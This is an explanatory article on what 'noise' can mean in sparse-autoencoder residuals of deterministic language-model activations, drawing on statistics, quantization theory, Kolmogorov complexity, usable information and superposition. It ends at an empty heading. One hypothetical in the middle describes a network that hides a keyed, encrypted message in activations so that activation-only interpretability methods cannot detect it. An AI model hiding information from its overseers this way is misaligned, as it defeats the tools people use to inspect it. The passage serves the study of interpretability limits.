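# What "Noise" Can Mean in the Activations of a Deterministic Neural Network

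## What is random and what is not in a trained network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern those steps, and they stay fixed afterward. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. One common approach breaks the intermediate results of the arithmetic into simpler parts, but in practice the parts do not add up to the whole. Researchers often call the remainder "noise". In most sciences that word means a random disturbance, but very little in a trained network is random.

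### The forward pass

Most of the work discussed here concerns language models. Such a model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each list. Each layer multiplies the list by matrices of weights, applies simple nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The list that a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. It is a vector x with n entries, where n is often several thousand. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the program running the model uses the scores to pick the next token.

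Training and using a model involve two steps that are random by design. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and engineers switch it off afterwards. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's scores, after the forward pass has ended. So in a trained model, x is a deterministic function of the text, with rounding in the hardware as the only exception. The size of that rounding is easier to judge once there is a residual to compare it with.

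### Taking an activation apart

Researchers usually assume that x is a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", with its own direction in activation space and its own strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are rarely active. The networks do this by giving features overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

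If large models do the same, a list of n directions is too short to hold all their features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a longer one. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write it as two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix with M rows, where M is much larger than n, and adds a constant vector. The function σ then sets most of the M results to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining nonzero number by the corresponding column of W_dec, then sums these products and another constant vector. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and M is its width. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to avoid assuming that they are the model's own features.

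Training adjusts the weights to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀ small on average. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second counts the nonzero coefficients, and λ sets how much the count matters relative to the error. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the second term and have σ keep only the k largest coefficients, a design known as TopK.

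The residual is the part of x that the reconstruction misses, e(x) = x − x̂. For example, suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary holds three directions of length one, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions and keeps only the largest coefficient (k = 1), and the constants are zero. For x = (3, 4.5), the coefficients are 3, 4.5 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4. The encoder keeps only 5.4, so x̂ = 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32) and e(x) = (−0.24, 0.18).

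How bad that is depends on how much the activations vary in the first place, which takes more than one input to establish. Here are three, with mean x̄ = (3, 3):

| x | x̂ | e(x) | ‖e(x)‖² | ‖x − x̄‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4.5) | (3.24, 4.32) | (−0.24, 0.18) | 0.09 | 2.25 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 8 |
| (1, 3.5) | (0, 3.5) | (1, 0) | 1 | 4.25 |

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean. Here it is the total of the fourth column divided by the total of the fifth, 2.09 / 14.5, or about 0.14. FVU measures only the geometric error. To test whether the missing part affects the model's predictions, Lieberum and colleagues replace x with x̂ during a forward pass and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

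Nothing in this calculation is random. The reconstruction x̂ is a function of x, so e(x) is an exact function of x too, and x is a function of the text. The input that produced (5, 1) leaves the residual (0, 1) every time someone runs it. In real models, some of this dependence is simple. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) fitted linear regressions from x to the squared length of e(x), and these accounted for 70% to 95% of its variation. A residual's "variance" or "distribution" comes only from drawing many inputs from a collection of texts.

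### Where variation does enter

Variation enters at four places, the most ordinary being the choice of inputs. If the toy calculation leaves out the input (3, 4.5), the mean moves to (3, 2.25) and the FVU rises from 0.14 to 2 / 11.125 = 0.18, although the network and the dictionary are unchanged. Lieberum and colleagues evaluate on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and mask out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Engels and colleagues also discard the first 200 tokens of every text, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Two papers can therefore report different FVUs for the same dictionary and both be correct.

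The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, including the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. Training with another seed produces another network, whose activations for the same text will differ. Some of that difference can have no effect on what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible linear map to a model's word vectors and undo it in the weights that follow, which changes the activations but leaves the model's behavior identical. Comparing the activations of two trained networks entry by entry is therefore not very informative. Fixing the seed may not fix the network either. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) cites earlier work in which low-level computing differences during training caused as much variance as a new seed. None of this adds randomness to a forward pass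 once training has ended.

The decomposition method has a seed and settings of its own. The toy example shows what a setting can do. With k = 2 instead of 1, the input (5, 1) keeps the coefficients 5 and 3.8, the reconstruction becomes (7.28, 3.04), and the residual changes from (0, 1) to (−2.28, −2.04). (An SAE trained with k = 2 would have learned weights that avoid this double counting, so the example exaggerates.)

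The effect of the method's seed is large in some experiments and small in others. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 directions on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the directions turned up across seeds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report a test with two much smaller dictionaries of 3,072 directions, in which 94% of the directions in one had a close counterpart in the other. A close counterpart meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but studies use different thresholds, so the percentages are not directly comparable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability fell as the SAE became less sparse, with about 64% of directions stable across seeds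 when it kept 64 coefficients, about 56% when it kept 128, and almost none when it kept 256.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the unstable directions fall together in low-dimensional regions of activation space that do recur from seed to seed, so it would be a mistake to dismiss these directions as noise. The paper interprets this as each run picking different axes for the same region. The activations in these experiments come from one fixed network, so the disagreement between seeds comes from the dictionary-learning method. Few people can check this on large models because it requires training expensive dictionaries several times. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), the successor collection for Gemma 3, includes extra seeds for some models, but for only one combination of width and sparsity each.

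Hardware is the last place randomness can enter, and the only one where x can change while the text and the weights stay the same. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. The number 1.00012, an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), becomes 1 in bfloat16 and float16, the two 16-bit formats that language models commonly run in. Because of rounding, the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

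Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay by Horace He, traces the differences between runs mainly to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, and it affects how a graphics processor (GPU) splits up long sums, and so the order of the additions. Many people instead blame parallel computing, on the theory that a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its cores happen to finish. The essay shows that this is mostly wrong. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and gave the same answer to the last bit every time.

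In the essay's main experiment, the model Qwen3-235B answered one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token so that sampling added no randomness. It gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. With the standard GPU routines replaced by ones that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Such routines still give different results on different types of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Results also depend on the number format. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got bit-identical results from repeated runs in the same 16-bit format, but switching between the two formats they tested changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the task.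 The differences arose mostly where the two top-scoring tokens were nearly tied, so a tiny error could swap them.

Once one token differs, the model is processing a different text, so later activations would differ even without rounding. To isolate the effect of rounding, Khatri gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters the same prompt, changed only the batch size, and compared activations at the last token. The table gives the median distance between two runs as a share of the activation's length, and the square of that share.

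| Number format | Distance relative to length of x | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.5% to 1.3% | 0.00002 to 0.0002 |
| float16 | 0.13% to 0.17% | 0.000002 to 0.000003 |
| float32 | zero, or about 0.00005% | zero, or below 10⁻¹² |

The FVU is a ratio of squares, so it is comparable to the last column. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues list a fitted floor of 0.186, the FVU that ever wider dictionaries would approach if the trend continued. Rounding error in the coarsest format is about a thousandth of that. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and Khatri divides by the whole length of x, while the FVU divides by the spread around the mean. Even if the mean made up nine tenths of the squared length, rounding error would be only about a hundredth of the residual. The gap is far wider for Gemma Scope, because Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision throughout.

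Khatri also found that the rounding differences had no consistent direction, that each batch size behaved like a fresh random draw, and that the differences grew little from layer to layer. These differences are the closest thing in the activations to noise in the physicist's sense, but they are much too small to be what researchers mean when they call a residual "noise".

"Noise" can have four other meanings. It can mean interference, in which other active features contribute to the reading of one feature because their directions overlap. It can mean structure that is present in the activation but that the network never uses, so removing it would not change the output. It can mean structure that the network may well use but the method has failed to find, because it is too rare or too complex for the dictionary. Or it can mean errors that were never in the network but that an SAE introduces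 on features it has already learned.

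## What "noise" means when nothing is random

In all four of these meanings, a second run of the network reproduces the "noise" exactly. Simulation engineers, telephone system designers, statisticians and cryptographers each defined noise in deterministic systems before interpretability researchers did, and their definitions disagree. The same object can be entirely noise under some definitions and contain none under others.

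An invented network makes the disagreement concrete. Suppose that at one layer the activation for a prompt t is the sum of two parts:

x(t) = g(t) + r(t)

The first part, g(t), consists of ordinary features. The second part, r(t), has 4,000 entries, each either +0.1 or −0.1. The network computes the signs by applying a pseudorandom function to the prompt and a 128-bit key stored in its weights. The function is deterministic, but without the key, nobody can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses with any feasible amount of computing. Training is very unlikely to produce such a component, but it is a useful extreme case because it is fully determined yet has no visible pattern.

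The squared length of r(t) is always 4,000 × 0.01 = 40. If g has a variance of 160, and an SAE reconstructs g perfectly and r not at all, the FVU is 40/200 = 0.2. That is close to Shi and colleagues' floor for Gemma 2 9B.

### Variation between repeated measurements

In a laboratory, noise is the variation between repeated measurements of the same thing. Say a chemist runs one mixture three times and gets yields of 12, 13 and 14, where a fitted model predicts 10. The squared differences from the prediction add up to 4 + 9 + 16 = 29. Of this, 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 is what statisticians call pure error, the scatter of the three runs around their own average of 13. The other 27 is three times the squared gap between 13 and 10. This part is called lack of fit, and repeating the measurement will not shrink it.

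This split requires repeated runs. *Two introductory examples*, a chapter of an online text on experimental design, uses it to compare two models. Three runs at the center of the design fit a curved model but not a straight-line one, which supports the hypothesis that the response saturates.

Some experiments are run on a computer program. Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, mention simulations of air flowing over a wing, gases burning in a flame and the safety of a nuclear reactor. Such programs are often slow, so engineers run them at a few settings and fit a faster formula to the results. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, point out that rerunning the code with the same inputs gives identical observations. If the chemist's three yields came from such a program, they would be 13, 13 and 13, so the pure error would be zero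 and the whole misfit of 27 would be lack of fit.

In a companion paper, Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989), in *Designs for Computer Experiments*, write the output of a simulator at settings w as

Y(w) = L(w) + Z(w)

where L is a simple model, such as a quadratic, and Z is the departure from it. Traditional practice treated Z as white noise, meaning independent random errors of measurement. A simulator usually has no measurement error, so Z is systematic, though some people had treated it as white noise anyway. Sacks and colleagues keep the probability but use it for something else. They model Z as a single draw from a family of smooth random functions, in which the departures at two settings a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−θd²). The probability then expresses uncertainty about the settings that nobody has run. At the settings already run, the method returns the observed value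 exactly.

This paid off in their first example, a simulation of propane breaking down under heat, with two unknown rate constants. They ran nine settings and then compared their predictions with the true output at 10,201 points. The average squared error was 1.6 to 2.2, depending on which of four mirror-image designs they used. A quadratic fitted by least squares to a standard nine-point grid had an error of 16.3. (Their nine settings also differed from the standard grid, so part of the gain may come from a better choice of runs.)

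Their second example, a model of burning methane with seven rate constants, is more relevant to activations. They tried an L with 36 terms, one with 8, and one that was only a constant. The prediction errors were similar each time, apparently because Z absorbed whatever L left out. So how much of the output counted as "departure" depended on which L the modelers chose.

In the laboratory, noise means variation between repeated measurements. By that definition, r(t) contains no noise except rounding error, which is tiny next to a typical residual. If you run the network on the same prompt a thousand times, you get the same 4,000 signs each time.

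Noise still depends on what counts as a repeat. Two runs of an identical prompt on the same hardware are repeats by any standard, but a thousand different texts are also repeats relative to the label "French" if that is the only label a researcher has given them. Everything that varies among those texts then becomes pure error, including r(t) and most of g(t). An identical rerun gives zero noise only because it holds every property of the input fixed, which analyses of activations seldom do.

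### What a class of models cannot express

In machine learning, lack of fit is also called deterministic noise, a term Abu-Mostafa uses in his lecture slides for the course *Learning From Data*. Suppose a learner can choose only from one class of functions, and h* is the function in that class closest to the target y. The deterministic noise at an input w is then y(w) − h*(w). He lists two main differences from random noise. Deterministic noise depends on the class of functions, and it is fixed for a given input.

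For example, let the target be y(w) = w², let the inputs be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the class contain only straight lines. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, so the deterministic noise is w² − 1/3, with a mean square of 4/45, or about 0.089. With the same target, the noise is zero if the class also includes quadratics. If the class contains only straight lines but the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is w − 1/6 and the mean square drops to 1/180, a sixteenth of what it was.

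This is called noise because of its effect on learning. In one of Abu-Mostafa's demonstrations, two learners fit a 50th-degree polynomial from a small sample without measurement error, one using 2nd-degree polynomials and the other 10th-degree ones. The 10th-degree class contains much better approximations to the target, yet the learner using it had an error of 7,680 on new inputs, against 0.120 for the other learner. The more flexible learner fits its curve to details that lie outside its class, just as it would fit measurement errors. With enough data this overfitting fades, leaving a fixed bias.

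The class of an SAE is the set of weighted sums of at most k directions from a list of M. A direction with no special relation to r(t) captures on average 1/4,000 of its squared length, and the best of 131,072 such directions captures only about half a percent. An SAE that keeps a few dozen coefficients does better to use them on g(t), so r(t) stays in the residual and is deterministic noise relative to that class. It is not noise relative to a larger class that can reconstruct it exactly, such as weighted sums of 4,000 perpendicular directions or programs that call the function with its key.

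Deterministic noise is the distance to the best member of the class, but training does not always find that member. A measured residual is therefore, on average, only an upper limit on what the class cannot express. In the toy example from the previous section, with two coefficients allowed, 5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) rebuilds (5, 1) exactly, so the deterministic noise is zero. But the encoder picked a worse pair of directions and left a large residual.

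### Rounding error treated as random

A digital telephone line rounds each voltage to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. The voltage determines the rounding error, so rounding 7.3 to a whole number always gives an error of −0.3. In *Spectra of Quantized Signals*, Bennett (1948) calculated how much distortion this causes in speech. When a signal sweeps across many levels, the error is spread about evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step. Its mean square is then close to q²/12 for steps of size q, or 0.083 for whole numbers. Bennett also found that with many steps, the errors in successive samples are practically uncorrelated unless the signal values themselves are almost perfectly correlated.

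For some calculations, one can treat the rounding error as random. *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996) gives the condition for this in terms of the characteristic function, which is the Fourier transform of the input distribution. If the transform is zero at all frequencies from just below 2π/q upward, the distribution has no detail as fine as one rounding step, q. The error is then uniform between −q/2 and q/2 and uncorrelated with the input, and every moment of the rounded signal (its mean, its mean square and so on) is the same as if one had added independent random noise with that uniform distribution.

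No real distribution meets the condition exactly, but a bell curve comes very close once its standard deviation is at least one step. At exactly one step, the formula for the variance is off by about one part in a hundred million. At that width, Bennett's formula gives a correlation of only about 1% between the rounding errors of neighboring inputs that are 90% correlated, but about 44% if the inputs are 99% correlated.

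Treating rounding error as noise can fail even when the condition holds. *Limits of Applicability of the Theory*, an appendix to Widrow and Kollár's textbook *Quantization Noise*, shows a slowly wandering Gaussian signal with a standard deviation of one quantization step. Between 1.4 and 2 seconds, the rounded signal stays constant. Over the next half second, it jumps back and forth audibly. The theory gives the right average for a long recording, but a listener hears short stretches. For a single input, the squared error can be anything from 0 to q²/4. Audio engineers deal with this by adding dither, a small random signal, before they round.

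The required step size also depends on the signal. *A Scaling Law for Bandwidth Under Quantization* (2026) finds that for pink noise, rounding error behaves as white noise at 4 bits or more. The signals with the steepest spectrum in the comparison, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies, need at least 10 bits.

In this third sense, a quantity is "noise" for a particular calculation if replacing it with a random one would give the same result. r(t) fits this definition better than rounding error does. Over any collection of distinct prompts that a researcher without the key could assemble, its entries average close to zero and have no detectable correlation with each other or with g(t). A variance computed with coin tosses in place of r(t) would be the same up to sampling error.

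When r is averaged over 10,000 different prompts, the typical size of an entry shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.001, but it stays at 0.1 when the prompts are 10,000 copies of the same boilerplate text. Real SAE residuals are further from random than in this example, since Engels and colleagues found that their length is largely predictable from x.

### The part no shorter description captures

All three notions so far need a collection, such as a set of repeated runs, a range of inputs or a long signal. In 1974 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a kind of statistics for a single object that uses no probabilities. Vereshchagin and Vitányi explain why one might want this in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. Suppose 100,000 tosses of a fair coin all come up 0. A method that names the fair coin as the source is a bad method, even though it is right. How the data came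 about is a separate question from how much pattern they contain.

The basic quantity is the Kolmogorov complexity K(b), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string b. To separate pattern from noise, one describes b in two steps. First one describes a set S of strings that includes b. Then one gives the position of b in that set, which takes log₂|S| bits. Kolmogorov's structure function shows how short the second step can be when the first step may use at most α bits:

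Φ_b(α) = min { log₂|S| : b ∈ S, K(S) ≤ α }

Suppose every second bit in a string of 1,000 bits is 0 and the others come from coin tosses. If α is tiny, the best available set is the set of all strings of 1,000 bits, and Φ is 1,000. The set "every second bit is 0" takes perhaps 50 bits to describe and has 2⁵⁰⁰ members, so Φ falls to 500 at about α = 50. After that, there is no pattern left to describe, so each extra bit of α can only add one more coin toss to the set's description. This lowers Φ by one bit at a time until it reaches 0 at about α = 550.

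Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the first 50 bits the meaningful information in the string and the remaining 500 its "noise". Models with fewer than 50 bits underfit the string, and models with more overfit it because the extra bits describe noise. The definition doesn't require a second sample or an assumption about where the string came from. In one of their examples, someone has to send a picture of rain through a narrow channel. The sender can transmit that it shows rain, and the receiver can put the drops anywhere.

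The split is not always this clean. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the structure function can take almost any shape that its definition allows. For some strings the drop comes only when α is large, so no simple set has the string as a typical member. The split is also impossible to compute in general, because a program can search for better and better sets, but no one can know when it has found the best one. No program can even steadily approach, from one side, the number that measures how well a model fits.

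The signs of r(t) for a million prompts form a string of 4 billion bits. Given the prompts, a program of perhaps 20,000 bits, including the key, can print the whole string. Φ falls to zero almost at once, so by Kolmogorov's measure the string contains practically no noise. If the signs had come from coin flips, the shortest program would be about 4 billion bits long and almost all of the string would be noise. No feasible test could tell the two strings apart without the key.

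The words "given the prompts" matter here because, if the weights were given too, the program would shrink to an instruction to run the network. That would be true of every activation and residual in every network, so none of them would contain noise by this definition. The algorithmic notion is informative about residuals only if we limit what the description can take as given.

### What a limited observer can use

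The string of signs is simple in principle and patternless in practice, and to express that a definition has to include the limits of whoever is looking. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in this way. An observer wants to predict Y from X and may use only predictors from a family V. Each predictor f takes a value of X and returns a probability for every possible value of Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family:

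H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y)

The usable information is the drop in uncertainty from seeing X, compared with the best prediction the observer could make without it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For example, let X be two fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Without X, the uncertainty about Y is one bit. An observer whose predictors can only use a weighted sum of the two tosses can do no better than a 50–50 prediction, so the usable information is zero. If the predictors can also use the product of the tosses, the observer can always predict Y correctly, and the usable information is one bit.

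If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian spread, it reduces to the variance explained by linear regression. The linear case applies to the FVU of an SAE. Let X be the SAE's coefficients and Y the activation. If the decoder is the best linear one, the FVU is the share of Y's variance that no linear predictor can explain from X.

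Computation can increase usable information, but not Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. For a reader who cannot break the code, the message contains almost no usable information until someone decrypts it.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to neural networks. One way to compare two networks is to "stitch" them by training a map from the activations of one to those of the other. The paper restricts these maps to a chosen family, because a comparison in Shannon's terms unrealistically assumes maps of unlimited complexity.

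Usable information is also easier to measure than Shannon information, because the family of predictors is known. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, though richer families need more samples. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative for a single case, when the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. The paper also warns against averaging over a subgroup and calling the result that subgroup's usable information, because the predictor was trained on a different mix of cases.

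Pseudorandom functions are the extreme case of information that exists but an observer cannot use. Bogdanov and Rosen's survey *Pseudorandom Functions* opens with a challenge from Alan Turing. He had put a small program on a computer in Manchester that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from the replies it had already given.

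*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) formally defines this kind of unpredictability. The function must be easy to compute with the key, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a truly random function, even if the algorithm chooses which inputs to try. Such functions exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The existence of one-way functions is an unproven assumption on which most of cryptography depends.

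For a researcher who has the prompts, the signs and any feasible program, but no key, the usable information from t to r(t) is practically zero out of a possible 4,000 bits. The obstacle is computing time, not a shortage of data. Bogdanov and Rosen point out that, in principle, a number of samples proportional to the length of the key is enough to learn the function. Here a single prompt would almost certainly be enough, because someone with unlimited computing time could try all 2¹²⁸ keys, and it is very unlikely that a wrong one would match all 4,000 signs.

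Interpretability researchers have the weights, which contain the key. Bogdanov and Rosen stress that the definition makes sense only if the key stays hidden from the observer, so the theory gives no reason to think that r(t) would resist analysis by someone who studied the weights. The theory applies to methods that use only prompts and activations, such as SAE training, which uses only activations.

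Now suppose the network in the example also has to pass on a message, such as a list of features in the prompt, coded as 4,000 bits. It flips the sign of each entry of r(t) where the message has a 1, which is essentially how Bogdanov and Rosen build an encryption scheme from a pseudorandom function. Without the key, the activations look the same as before, but a later layer that has the key can undo the flips and read the message. If a researcher replaced r(t) with coin tosses, every feasible statistic of the activations would stay the same, but the network would lose information it needs.

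### Noise relative to what

Whether r(t) is noise thus depends on four choices, each with an option that makes it noise and another that does not.

| What one has to choose | r(t) is noise | r(t) is not noise |
|---|---|---|
| Class of descriptions | sums of a few dozen directions from a learned list | programs that include the key |
| Budget | any feasible computation without the key | a search through all 2¹²⁸ keys |
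| Purpose | estimating variances and correlations | keeping the network's output unchanged, if a later layer decodes a message |
| Set of cases | many different prompts | many copies of one prompt |

The statement "20% of this activation is noise" doesn't specify any of the four choices, so two researchers who agree about the network could still disagree about the statement. A complete version might be "On 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens, a trained SAE with 131,072 directions and at most 50 coefficients per token leaves 20% of the variance unexplained." This version specifies the class, the budget and the cases, and the purpose is to rebuild the activation with a small squared error. Whether the network needs the missing 20% concerns a different purpose, and testing it would require changing the activation during a forward pass.

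## Interference between overlapping features

When Elhage and colleagues introduced superposition, they used "noise" and "interference" interchangeably. A short calculation shows that whether interference can explain a residual depends on where the interference occurs.

### The reading of a single feature

Suppose an activation is exactly a sum of features, x = Σ f_i w_i. Here w_i is the direction of feature i, with length one, and f_i is its strength on the given input, which is zero when the feature is absent. To find out how strong feature j is, a later layer can take the dot product of x with w_j. The result is the reading of feature j:

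w_j · x = f_j + Σ_{i≠j} f_i (w_i · w_j)

The first term is the true strength, because w_j · w_j = 1. The sum is the interference, to which each other active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with w_j.

For example, take 10,050 features with randomly drawn directions in 1,000 dimensions. The overlap of two such directions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. If a text activates 50 features, each with strength 1, the reading of a silent feature is a sum of 50 small overlaps, with a variance of 50/1000 = 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. A layer that treats a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5 will wrongly detect a silent feature 1.27% of the time. With 10,000 silent features, that gives roughly 130 false detections, more than twice the number of active features.

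A higher threshold removes most of the false firings but loses true ones. Having fewer active features helps much more:

| Active features | Threshold | Spread of a silent reading | Silent features that fire | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.003 | practically none |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 8 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 130 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 570 | 6 |

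This is why Elhage and colleagues found superposition only when features were sparse. Their toy networks also learned to add a negative bias before the ReLU, which removes small interference.

Because the forward pass is deterministic, the false firings caused by interference are the same each time the network processes the same text. Interference looks random only across texts, because each text activates a different set of features.

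Interference is even partly random only when features are rare and mostly unrelated to each other, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out. When features are correlated, interference can carry part of the signal. Suppose two features always have the same strength f, and the network gives both the same direction with a length of 1/√2 instead of 1. The activation then has length √2 · f, and the reading of either feature is f, the correct value. Half of that reading comes from the feature itself and half is interference from the other feature. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors such arrangements because features that support each other can have shorter directions, while filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of about full length.

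### In the reading, but not in the vector

The 130 false firings are errors in reading x. The vector is still exactly the sum of 50 directions, so someone who knew which 50 features were active, and how strongly, could subtract them and have zero left.

A smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows that the two kinds of error are only loosely connected. Three features share two dimensions, with their directions at 120° to each other, so every overlap is −1/2 and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. The table uses these directions to read the features, applying a ReLU to each reading, and then to rebuild the activation from those readings.

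| True strengths | x | Readings | After the ReLU | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | w₁ | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | −w₃ | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | ½ |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

In the first row, the interference is large and the ReLU removes all of it. In the last row, three active features cancel out and give the same activation as an empty input, so no decoder could recover them. The residual is still zero, because an empty sum rebuilds a zero vector. Only the second row leaves a residual. The strengths (1, 1, 0) would have rebuilt x exactly, but the readings were half as large, so the residual is an error introduced by this decoder's way of estimating the strengths.

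Interference enters the activations themselves when a later layer computes on a false reading. Suppose the next layer applies ReLU(reading − 0.5) to each of the 10,050 features in the earlier example and writes each result along a new random direction. The 50 active features write about 0.5 each and contribute about 15 to the new activation's squared length. The 130 false firings, from features absent from the text, exceed the threshold by only 0.08 on average, but together they add about 1.4, nearly a tenth as much as the active features.

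That part is as real as any other part of the new vector. An SAE trained on the later layer would need about 130 extra coefficients to reconstruct it, and one that keeps only 50 would leave most of it in the residual. So interference in one layer can add to the SAE residual in the next. But the size of the effect depends on the threshold, and training would probably find a better one than 0.5.

### Why the bound on total interference does not bound the residual

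Overlap has a minimum. For D directions of length one in n dimensions, with D larger than n, Shi and colleagues give the bound

Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)² ≥ D(D − n)/n

The proof uses the D × D matrix of dot products between the directions. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to D. At most n eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in n dimensions. The sum of the matrix's squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when n of them equal D/n. That minimum is n × (D/n)² = D²/n. The diagonal contributes D, so the squared dot products between different directions sum to at least D²/n − D = D(D − n)/n.

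With 10,050 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlaps between distinct features add up to at least about 91,000, counting each pair twice. Random directions give about 101,000, so the best possible arrangement would reduce the total by only a tenth. The spread of readings for an inactive feature would fall from 0.22 to 0.21.

The bound applies only to the readings, so a decomposition need not leave a corresponding amount of the activation unexplained. In the first row of the table above, two of the three readings are false, but multiplying each reading by its direction and adding the results gives w₁ − ½w₂ − ½w₃ = 1.5w₁, and two thirds of that is exactly x. The same method works for any set of directions that reaches the minimum, because the sum is always (D/n) · x.

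An SAE keeps only a few coefficients, so it can't use this trick. The bound matters only if the errors in the coefficients are unavoidable, and it sets a minimum on them only under narrow conditions. It assumes that the features vary independently and by the same amount, that they aren't sparse, and that a linear decoder reads each feature along the feature's own direction. Shi and colleagues show that choosing better reading directions lowers the minimum error, in units of one feature's variance, from D(D − n)/n to D − n. In the example, the minimum falls from about 91,000 to 9,050.

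Decoders that exploit sparsity can do better still. If at most k features are active, the number of dimensions a fixed linear map needs to read them all to a given accuracy grows nearly as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of x can recover every strength exactly with a number of dimensions that grows as k log(D/k), if the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. With k = 50 and D = 10,050, k log(D/k) is about 265, but the number of dimensions needed is this value times a constant factor.

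Overlap can even reduce the loss. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied a network that compresses many sparse inputs into d dimensions and reads them out through an odd power, such as a cube. If each input is active with probability p, the best reduction in loss with perpendicular directions or a linear readout is of order p · d. They proved that overlapping directions and a cubic readout raise the best reduction to order p · d³, as long as p is below about 1/d³ and there are more than d³ inputs.

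An SAE can also leave a residual without any interference. If all features are perpendicular, the bound is zero, but the residual still contains any features missing from the SAE's dictionary. So even if we knew how many features and dimensions Gemma 2 9B has, those numbers would not explain the fitted floor of 0.186 in its FVU. Interference matters for an SAE mainly because its encoder is a single linear map followed by a threshold, which can pick the wrong features or give the right ones the wrong strengths.

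### Interference weights in a toy model

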